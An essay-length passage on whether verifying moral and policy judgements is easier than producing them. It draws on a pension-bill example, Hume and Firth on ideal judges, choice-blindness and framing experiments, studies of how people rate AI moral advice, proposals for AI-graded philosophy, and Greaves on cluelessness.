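Philosophers call a standard response-dependent when being good consists in what suitable judges would endorse under suitable conditions. Humor is an example, since a joke that nobody would ever laugh at is not funny. On such a standard, the verdict of Aristotle's guest does override the cook's. The cook may have trained for ten years and can often predict what the guest will enjoy, but if the guest disagrees, the prediction was wrong. The guest can judge the dish from one mouthful, so the generator–verifier gap is very large.

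Hardly anyone thinks that every reaction counts, though, since someone with a heavy cold, for example, is a poor judge of soup. In his 1757 essay on taste, David Hume trusted only the joint verdict of critics with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted wine from a barrel. Both called it good, but one noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughed at them until the barrel was emptied and they found an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. The two men didn't have to know how to make wine, but they needed a finer palate than the rest of the company had. Without the key, nobody could have known whether they had really tasted leather and iron or were only pretending.

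In ethics the conditions are usually stricter. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed right actions as those that an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone affected, and has no stake or passion in the matter. For the pension bill, those facts include how likely a roofer is to be out of work at 66, so the analyst still needs the forecast p before her approval counts for anything.

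Firth's observer doesn't need to hold a particular job, either. A minister who learned the facts and set aside his career interests would meet the conditions as well as any analyst. The people the bill affects do have a special claim, since a 62-year-old roofer knows what it is like to climb a ladder with a ruined back. But he has authority only about his own life, and the bill affects millions of other people.

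Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), argues that if moral truth consisted in people's attitudes, AI systems would find it easier to discover, because one can verify what people would care about under given conditions. This is partly right. A government could give 200 citizens two weeks with actuaries and roofers and then ask which bill they endorse. But nobody can teach those citizens all the relevant facts. Two equally accurate briefings might also lead them to endorse different bills, and experiments have found that even smaller changes can shift people's moral verdicts. If both briefings meet the conditions, the standard doesn't determine which bill is better.

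Some judges may be unable to meet the conditions. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI that can't feel pleasure or pain couldn't see that pleasure is desirable, and offers two remedies. The AI could rely on the intuitions it picks up from human writing, or people could build conscious AI systems to do the moral thinking. An AI that relied on human writing would be like a critic who has read every restaurant review but never eaten. The critic might predict the guests' verdicts extremely well, but if their enjoyment is the standard, the guests could still overrule the critic.

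### If the answer does not depend on us

Many people think cruelty would be wrong even if everyone were calm and well-informed and still approved of it. If they are right, ethical questions have correct answers, as a sudoku does, but we have nothing like the sudoku grid to check those answers against.

If the answer to an ethical question is independent of us, a whole community can get it wrong. Aristotle, who thought a guest judges a feast better than the cook does, also argued that some people are slaves by nature, and most of the free Greeks around him accepted slavery. The assembly that Cleon addressed voted for mass execution one day and narrowly against it the next, so it was wrong at least once. Someone with a response-dependent view can also explain these cases, by saying that the Greeks would have judged differently if they had known and imagined more. But if the answer is independent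 of us, even judges who knew and imagined everything could agree and be mistaken.

Aristotle's argument from numbers depends on how often each person judges correctly. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority judges better than its members. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Adding more voters strengthens whichever tendency they have. Aristotle seems to have sensed this danger, since he claimed good collective judgement only for people who are not utterly degraded. But somebody would have to score the voters against the truth to find out which side of 50% they are on.

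A judge who distrusts the crowd might look for a moral expert instead, but would have trouble recognizing one. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. A moral expert doesn't need another expert's advice, and a person who does need it lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is right, and therefore whether the adviser is an expert. Plato's patient has the same difficulty with doctors but can at least count how many people they cure, and moral advice has no comparable measure.

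The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to judge between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts side with each, their qualifications, whether they have an interest in the answer, and their track records. A layperson choosing between doctors can rely largely on track records, which are also the reason medical qualifications mean something. But nobody has a record of correct answers about what workers owe pensioners. A doctorate in ethics shows that other moral philosophers thought well of the holder, but moral philosophers haven't converged on a theory.

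A layperson can still notice that an adviser contradicts himself, gets the facts wrong or owns shares in a pension fund. She can also test him on cases she is already certain about, such as the plan to confiscate a minority's savings. These checks help her reject an adviser but do little to show that one is reliable. A Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, and a utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, may both pass and then give opposite advice about the pension bill.

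Moral knowledge may still be possible. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't directly verify, for example that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. Somebody may well likewise know what workers owe pensioners, but a supervisor also has to be able to tell who that person is.

### If nothing settles the disagreement

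When two people have the same facts, reason without mistakes and still disagree about what matters, it may be that neither is wrong. Suppose everyone accepts that a pension bill makes pensioners better off by 0.3 and workers worse off by 0.2. A judge who gives pensioners a share w of the total weight, and workers the rest, then values the change at

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.2

which is above zero when w is greater than 0.4. A judge who gives pensioners half the weight gets +0.05 and approves. A judge who gives them 30% gets −0.05 and refuses. Each can check the other's arithmetic and find nothing wrong with it.

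Anyone can verify that the bill is an improvement if pensioners are given more than 40% of the weight. Publishing that figure would help voters, and it is probably the closest thing to an answer key for this kind of question. Parliament still has to pass or reject the bill, and it cannot determine which weight to use by further checking. Some people then assess the fairness of the procedure that produced the bill instead.

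A judge can make mistakes even when her own values are the only standard, because she may not know them well. Someone who has always said 30% might say 50% after meeting the roofer. It is hard to tell, perhaps even for her, whether she has corrected a mistake about her values or acquired new ones.

### Judging values and acting on them

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that judging is easier than choosing in matters of value too. He expects an AI system's values to carry over to new situations better than its abilities do. He thinks that values are fairly simple, and that language models learn them with little extra training because people write about them so much. He was responding to a common worry that as an AI system becomes more advanced, its abilities will carry over but the values its developers trained into it will not, so it will pursue a distorted version of them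 very effectively.

His evidence from machine learning is that reward models are often small additions to a large language model, and that they work well although developers put little effort into them. He adds that language models can tell ethical from unethical situations about as well as people can, or at least not obviously worse. But the addition can be small because the underlying language model already understands the text. Its size shows only that reaching a verdict takes little extra computation once a system understands the situation.

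Developers also judge a reward model by how closely it agrees with human raters. This test is sensible if human responses are the standard for value judgements, but much weaker if the standard is independent of us. For example, a reward model trained on the verdicts of free Athenians would have passed the test while rating slavery as acceptable.

Millidge also argues that judges can be cautious. A system that judges can rate an option as bad when its value is uncertain, whereas a system that acts has to handle uncertainty in just the right way to reach its goal. This caution works only when refusing is safe, which is not the case with a failing pension fund.

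The rest of his evidence comes from ordinary life. He says young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. He also says most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and very few because they mistake bad situations for good ones. But the first of those causes counts against him, since a person who doesn't know what she wants has nothing to judge by. Children can also know what they want and still judge badly, as when a four-year-old wants ice cream for dinner.

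One critic of the argument said that people misjudge all the time, giving as an example "Biden was a great president", or the same sentence about Trump. The critic wrote that there are many things some people call good and others call bad. A defender replied that the claim was about judgements that are mistaken by a person's own values, not somebody else's.

This reply defends the claim by narrowing it. If a judgement is checked only against the judge's own values, two voters who disagree about a president may both be judging well, so an AI developer who wants a verdict to train on has to choose whose to use. People may also still often go wrong by their own values. Someone who rates presidents by their effect on wages, for example, needs to know what wages would have been under the other candidate, which nobody has observed.

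The two then discussed cases where the values are fixed and the question is whether an action will do good. The defender thought people are much better at judging than at doing, and gave the example of social reformers, who are often right to reject a custom as bad but then fail to devise a better one. The critic asked about harder cases, including whether a California AI bill, SB 1047, would do more good than harm by some stated set of values. The defender predicted that the amended bill would be too weak to have much effect either way. The governor vetoed it, so the prediction was never tested.

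Millidge claims that people can fairly easily tell whether a *hypothetical situation* would be good. This claim concerns the valuation u, but judging a bill also requires the forecast p. Millidge could therefore be right about u without having shown much about how easy it is to judge a bill.

In a related discussion, a programmer suggested that whether judging is easier than doing depends on the scale of what is being judged. If a colleague takes over the next step of the programmer's own code, checking that step is harder than doing it, because it belongs to a larger plan in the programmer's head. A finished piece of work is much quicker to review than to write. A reviewer often can't tell whether it was the right thing to build without the plan for the whole project, although a few months of use may show this. To be confident that the company is heading in the right direction, the programmer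 would want to make that decision personally.

The programmer also said they didn't know their own values at the highest level, and expected to be mostly confused by whatever an AI with full control of the future had done. The defender thought such cases were unusual and felt surer of their own values. The programmer doubted this, since most people can't say with confidence whether moving country or changing jobs was a good decision. The pension reform belongs near the top of the programmer's scale, with the company's direction, and also has the problem that the people it affects value different things.

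### Philosophy without an answer key

If people don't know what they value, AI systems might help them work it out, but people would have to trust those systems to do philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued for years that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. He also says that nobody understands philosophical reasoning as well as mathematicians understand proof. Forethought, the research organisation that published the Bentham's Bulldog essay, interviewed him about whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", roughly the question of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works, before they can trust an AI's answers. They also discussed whether AI systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, maths and science. Jason Wei's "law" about verification suggests such a lag.

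Dai worries about partial success in particular. In an earlier online discussion, he wrote that AI systems were so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusted them with it. If they seemed to improve more than they had, many more people would trust them, and it might be hard to persuade those people to stop. So he expects human judges to reject terrible philosophy but fail to tell good philosophy from a convincing imitation.

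People can sometimes check reasoning without a theory of it. Mathematicians recognised valid proofs for about two thousand years before anyone wrote down an adequate formal logic, so philosophers might be able to check arguments without a theory of philosophical reasoning (metaphilosophy). But philosophers seldom resolve a disagreement by finding a faulty step, as mathematicians usually can.

Someone replying to Dai thought the disagreement goes deeper, to what counts as philosophy. Suppose someone asks an AI how to know whether something is true. If it answers in the style of Jacques Derrida, with talk of undecidability and deferred meaning, an analytic philosopher will call the answer bad philosophy. If it recommends evidence and logic, a committed phenomenologist may call the answer so bad that it isn't philosophy at all. Each philosopher has a criterion for a successful answer, but they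 share no criterion for choosing between those criteria. If that is right, a solution to metaphilosophy that satisfied one tradition might not count as a solution in the other.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and gives odds of perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution never selected them for it, so a deliberate effort should do better. At the least, future systems might be like extremely sharp philosophers, better than any human at raising objections and stating claims precisely, which would help a human judge reject bad arguments. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't expect such systems to converge on the answers, since human philosophers haven't.

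To get further, the essay proposes improving AI systems in stages. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems, and developers could train on the grades until the systems were somewhat better than most of their graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on, much as in recursive reward modelling. Graders would mark the quality of the reasoning and, as far as possible, ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

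Without that last rule the ladder would only reproduce the first graders' opinions, but the rule also limits what the grades can show. People who admire Parfit's arguments often admire his critics' arguments too, and where the two sides contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. Several ladders could then reach different conclusions, even with excellent reasoning at every rung. Bentham's Bulldog also allows that the ability to recognise good philosophy may, at some level, no longer exceed the ability to do it. Small losses would also add up. If each generation passed on 95% of what its graders got right, and nothing made up the loss, about 60% would be left after ten generations.

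Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AI systems as graders and trusting them where they agree. But they might agree because they all learned the same errors from the same human writing, rather than because they found the truth.

The essay calls a plan from Carl Shulman arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One set of rules might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in maths, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask the best performer the questions whose answers can't be checked. This is an ingenious response to the credentials problem, because the moral adviser would have a track record, though in other subjects.

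Success in those subjects may not carry over. Two systems could reason identically except that one gives pensioners half the weight and the other gives them 30%. They would make the same forecasts and prove the same theorems, so no number of checkable questions could distinguish them. Bentham's Bulldog grants the general point that being right about morality may require the right starting intuitions, and that careful reasoning from wrong ones may only make a person consistently wrong, but answers in the essay that superintelligent systems would presumably lack the standard human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. Not everyone regards neglecting scale as a bias in ethics. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the numbers alone give no reason to save five strangers rather than one.

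A reader commented below the essay that a superintelligent AI will one day tell people that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of us, is false, and that philosophers like the essay's author will refuse to believe it. The essay's approach leaves room for this refusal, because graders may treat a sufficiently wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning, as they would if an AI concluded that the Earth is flat. A grader who is certain of moral realism could therefore mark an AI down for denying it, and a grader who rejects realism could mark an AI down for defending it.

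## How steady moral and political judgements are

Even without a ground truth for scoring accuracy, one can test how steady an analyst's judgement of the pension bill is by checking whether she gives the same verdict when only irrelevant things change. Suppose she reads on Monday that the bill cuts pensions by 10%. On Friday, having forgotten it, she reads that the same bill preserves 90% of their value. If she rejects it on Monday and approves it on Friday, she was wrong once, assuming one of those verdicts is correct.

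If a judge's verdicts change with the wording of a question, that limits how accurate she can be. Suppose she approves a bill 80% of the time under one wording and 30% of the time under another, and sees each wording equally often. She approves it 55% of the time overall, so she is right 55% of the time if the bill deserves approval and 45% of the time if it doesn't. A response-dependent standard counts a choice as right if suitable judges would endorse it, so it gives no answer when their endorsement changes with the wording. A judge who approves everything is perfectly steady, though, so steadiness alone is little evidence of accuracy.

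### Defending answers one never gave

Many people will defend the opposite of a view they gave a few minutes earlier if they believe it is the view they gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this effect, called choice blindness, with a trick from stage magic. They had already found it when people chose between jams and teas. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the volunteers rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a volunteer folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions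 of the same statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted.

The experimenters then reversed two of each volunteer's answers and asked the volunteer to read out and explain three, including those two. Volunteers noticed about half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. Counting only cases where all three agreed, 53% of the volunteers argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. The unnoticed reversals moved an answer by an average of 4.4 points. Volunteers who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals. Those who felt strongly about the particular statement were better, but even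 when the original answer was a 1 or a 9, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried a similar trick on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line and gave their views on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as petrol tax and private hospitals. For 113 of the 160 people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other coalition, changing about seven answers per person, and stuck it over the first. Participants explained about four of the changed answers and corrected 22% of those. Afterwards, 92% had a total score that favoured the other coalition, and all of them accepted it as their own. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved by an average of 16 millimetres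 towards the false score, compared with 2 millimetres among the 47 people whose answers were unchanged.

The paper's best-known figure, that 48% of these voters were open to changing sides, is weaker than it sounds. It includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the trick. Only 10% crossed from one coalition to the other, while 19% went from a firm choice to undecided and 6% went the other way. The experimenters revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes would have lasted. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they may have kept some trace of their real views.

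The volunteers were shown what seemed to be a record of their own answers, which people can reasonably trust over their memory, so the experiments don't show that people would answer at random if asked twice. What they suggest about reasons is more troubling. Leike and colleagues hoped that explanations would make yes-or-no questions easier to judge, because an explanation is easier to evaluate than to write. But these volunteers could produce a coherent explanation for either answer within minutes, so a good explanation of a verdict may be weak evidence for it.

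### The order of cases and the choice of words

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people considered moral cases changed the verdicts of philosophers and two comparison groups by similar amounts, even though philosophers teach such cases. Each group saw pairs of cases in different orders. In the Switch version of the trolley problem, for example, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push version, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The order also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. 62% endorsed it in one order and 46% in the other.

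In the follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a variant with a trapdoor, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. The effects were not detectably smaller among philosophers, participants told to reflect, or those who claimed expertise on these problems.

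Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. Other philosophers shifted less, from 42% to 52%, but there were too few ethicists to conclude that they are less steady. The effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect did not recur, with 59% of philosophers endorsing it in one order and 62% in the other.

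Wording had a larger effect than order. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 for certain, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% did when they were described by how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. If one of the two programmes is the right choice, philosophers who saw each wording equally often would choose it at most about 55% of the time.

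Perhaps neither programme is better. Both save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about that average can choose either without making a mistake. But the wording then decided the choice for nearly half of the philosophers, and few of them would give it as their reason. Another defence is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably knew the numbers were exact. They add that this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second scenario each person saw, but those answers were closer to an even split.

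The order of the cases could also matter for a good reason. Reading Push first may remind someone that flipping the switch kills a person too, which would make their later verdict on Switch better informed. This would be a fair defence of people new to these problems, but it applies less well to the philosophers, 77% of whom already knew them.

### One at a time or side by side

A judge may also reverse her ranking of two options depending on whether she sees them together or separately. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both offered the experienced candidate more, about $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only the candidate with high grades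 offered $32,700, while those who saw only the experienced one offered $26,800.

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw the other candidate's 10. When they judged a candidate in isolation, they relied on the quality they could evaluate.

Judgements about fairness and public priorities can also reverse depending on whether people see the options together or separately. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a dispute between neighbours with two possible settlements. One gives the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gives them $500 each. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when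 they rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. In another experiment, participants who saw two candidates together voted for one who would bring 5,000 jobs and had a minor conviction over one who would bring 1,000 and had a clean record. The candidate with the clean record did better when the two were rated separately. People also offered more to protect farm workers from skin cancer than to save Australian mammals from hunters when they saw both appeals, but they offered more for the mammals when they saw only one appeal.

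Telling people the range of values can remove the reversal. Students who judged CD players separately gave little weight to a distortion figure of 0.003%, and offered $212 for the player with the better sound and $256 for one that held more discs. When Hsee told other students that distortion ran from 0.002% to 0.012% across the market, they offered $222 and $177, in line with the students who saw both players. Similarly, an analyst who reads that a pension bill replaces 58% of a worker's final wage needs something like a table of what other countries pay, and at what age, to judge whether that figure is high or low.

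It seems right for judges to compare the programmers and the CD players, because comparison gives them knowledge they lacked. It is less clear that they should compare the settlements. Comparison makes the extra $100 more noticeable, but someone who thinks equal treatment should come first could say that it distracted people from what matters. Raters who train AI systems usually compare two answers, whereas a user usually reads one. If comparison changes ratings of moral advice as it changed ratings of Hsee's candidates, developers could be training systems towards answers that users would rate lower.

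### Readers' ratings of AI advice

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with columns by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The paper's first study compared a different GPT model's moral explanations with those of ordinary people and found small differences in favour of the AI. Scientific American quotes the preprint's claim that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title limits the claim to "perceived moral expertise".

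Judging by the ratings, readers didn't find GPT-4o's advice repellent or stupid, so it's unlikely to have been full of errors that anyone would reject. The ratings also show that someone choosing an adviser by how the advice reads might well choose the model. They can't show that the advice was correct, because the readers had no correct answers to compare it with and didn't see what happened to anyone who followed it. If good advice is whatever suitable judges would endorse, the ratings are stronger evidence that the advice was good, but only if 900 people recruited online are suitable judges of other people's family quarrels.

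Hsee's results suggest another problem. A reader can tell at once whether a reply is fluent and sympathetic, but needs to know a good deal to tell whether it overlooks a stepchild's interests. There is some evidence that this affects ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without being told which was which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human texts and attributes the model's lead to style. This objection applies less to Dillion and colleagues' study, because Appiah is a much better writer than most undergraduates, though he also writes his newspaper column to entertain people who don't have the problem.

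People also judge advice differently when they know who wrote it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, published in March 2026, people preferred the AI's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know the source and in 47% when they did. The source can be a good reason to trust advice less, even though knowing it doesn't change how good the advice is.

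### How far people and AI judges agree

If AI systems do some of the judging, their judgements may differ from people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of ratings by GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad ones as worse.

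Both findings can be true because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If people rate three acts at 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates them at 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect but every score is 2 too high. The model ranks the acts as people do, but if the pass mark is 5, it passes an act that people fail. High correlation is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can compare acts than that it can judge whether an act meets a standard. The human average also doesn't show how far the 940 people agreed with each other, since an average of 4 on a seven-point scale may mean that everybody said 4 or that half said 1 and half said 7.

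AI systems can also give different answers to the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, from December 2025, reports how GPT-4o responded when researchers asked it the same question 1,000 times. It said yes to pulling the lever in the trolley problem 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. It never said yes to pushing a man off a footbridge, and said no 89% of the time. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, said yes to pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers. It is far steadier than GPT-4o on that question, but this doesn't settle whether one should pull the lever. Both models are old, and newer ones may be steadier.

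### Clear cases, and many judges

Moral judgement may be steadier than these experiments suggest, because most of them use hard cases. None of them shows that rewording the plan to confiscate a religious minority's savings would make it popular. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of the cases, ratings of pushing a man to his death moved by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect by psychology's usual standards. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects judgements only of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when those actions come straight after one that people find unacceptable.

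If the pattern holds for policies, a judge will reject a plainly wrong proposal whatever order she reads them in, but her approval of a proposal may depend on what she read just before it. Reasonable people find proposals like the retirement-age reform acceptable on some days and not on others, and parliaments spend most of their time on proposals of this kind.

A parliament has many members, and averaging their scores removes some of the unsteadiness. Suppose that each of n judges makes an error with two parts: a bias b that all of them share, and a random part with standard deviation σ that is independent from judge to judge. The expected squared error of their average is

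b² + σ²/n

If judges share a bias of b = 1 point on a ten-point scale, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of σ = 2, the expected squared error is 5 for one judge and 1.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 1, because averaging does not remove the shared bias.

If panel members share a bias, a larger panel can be more sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose 101 people vote independently and respond to the two wordings as the philosophers did. The majority will choose the gamble if the text counts deaths and reject it if the text counts lives saved, each with a probability above 99.9%. A single philosopher's choice is less predictable. The panel looks steadier because its members agree, but the person who writes the briefing can almost always determine the result.

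One remedy is to give each wording to half the panel. The two biases then partly cancel, and the vote comes out at about 55% to 45%, so people can at least see that the question is close. This works only for biases someone has thought of, and only if the two wordings are equally far from neutral.

### What producers' unsteadiness does to the gap

The people who draft a pension bill have the same weaknesses as the people who judge it, because they too see the options in a particular order and described in a particular way. If the judge is no steadier than the drafter, her advantage shrinks, but how much remains depends on her task.

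Suppose the quality of a ministry's drafts follows a bell curve, and a judge's errors are independent of that quality and vary as much as the quality does. A perfect judge who picks the better of two drafts gains 0.56 standard deviations of quality on average over a random pick, and this judge still gains 0.40. But suppose she has to certify single drafts as good enough, meaning at least one standard deviation above the ministry's average, which about one draft in six achieves. If she approves every draft that looks good enough to her, about 55% of those she approves will fall short.

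More judges would help if their errors were independent. When picking between two drafts, nine such judges averaging their scores would gain about 0.53, compared with 0.40 for one judge or for nine who all make the same errors. The producer of the drafts may share those errors too. A ministry that thinks only in terms of lives saved will write drafts that look good in those terms, and a judge who thinks the same way will approve them.

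Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich in which people's moral judgements depended on whether they or somebody else was acting. Philosophers showed this bias about as strongly as other people, but in the opposite direction. So a judge who disagrees with the person who made a choice may have noticed a mistake, or may disagree only because she isn't the one acting.

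Like Hsee's students who saw the options side by side, the ministry's staff can also compare. They have seen dozens of drafts and know which figures are unusually generous or stingy, while the analyst usually gets one bill. She doesn't have to search for a good draft, but she also misses what the ministry learned about the figures by searching. She can recover part of that knowledge by asking for the three best drafts the ministry discarded, though she then has to read four bills instead of one.

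## Judging before and after the consequences arrive

An analyst judging the pension bill today has to judge it partly by its effects decades from now. She doesn't have to search for the best version, but she needs the forecast p(s|a) as much as the ministry did. She might hope to judge the bill with less foresight than the ministry needed, or she might wait until its consequences have arrived.

### When unforeseen effects cancel

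The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have no idea what most consequences of their actions will be. In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* break his argument into steps. Many important acts affect which people will exist, and many trivial acts help bring such acts about. The effects then spread in ways nobody can trace, so people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences.

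Lenman meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. But Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, points out that it affects any theory on which consequences matter at all, which includes every plausible one. She also rejects the reply that effects fade with time. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. Nor does she accept that the good and bad effects cancel out. If a million later effects each independently add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 800 units from zero, so a judge who can foresee only one unit of benefit would pick the act that turns out better barely more than half the time.

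Greaves thinks a judge can still compare the *expected* values of two acts. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the judge gives both stories the same probability, they cancel out in the comparison, so she can ignore them.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the next book a friend will take off a shelf could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one in ten, because it could be any of ten colours. Lenman rejects the principle for this reason. Greaves replies that some restricted version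 must be right, even though nobody has worked out exactly what the restrictions are, because people rely on one whenever they bet on a coin or trust the statistics of a medical trial.

### When they leave the comparison open

Greaves thinks indifference doesn't help when there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in each direction and nobody knows how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving those children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical. Greaves also mentions large government decisions, such as whether to go to war and whether to raise taxes to pay for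 schools.

The pension bill probably belongs with them. Raising the retirement age keeps grandparents at work, so they can mind fewer grandchildren, and some couples may have fewer children as a result. But it also holds down pension contributions, which leaves young couples with more money to raise children. Suppose that the bill's foreseeable effects are worth +1, and that its long-run effects are worth either +10, with probability q, or −10. Its expected value is then

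1 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 9

which is above zero when q is greater than 0.45. If the long-run effects were as symmetrical as the stories about the old lady, q would be 0.5 and the analyst could approve the bill for its foreseeable benefit of 1. But if the evidence tells her only that q is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the value lies between −1 and +3. Whether the bill is better than nothing then depends on which q she picks.

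Greaves describes such a judge as having a set of probability functions that disagree about which act is best, and considers three rules for choosing. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act does better on every function in the set, so the analyst may either approve or reject the bill. On a strict rule, an act is permissible only if no other act does better on any function, so she may do neither. On the third rule, which Greaves thinks best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, it is indeterminate whether she may approve the bill. None of these rules ranks the two options. The ministry is in the same position, so there is no generator–verifier gap on this question.

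*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies to Lenman that high stakes nobody can see don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Greaves doubts how much the problem matters, because people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most of them learn to live with it. She also considers a sceptic who says that a rational person settles on a probability and acts on it. This may be good advice for someone who has to act, but it's less help to someone supervising the analysts, because an analyst who settles on 0.44 will reject the bill, one who settles on 0.46 will approve it, and neither can point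 to a mistake by the other.

### How far ahead experts can see

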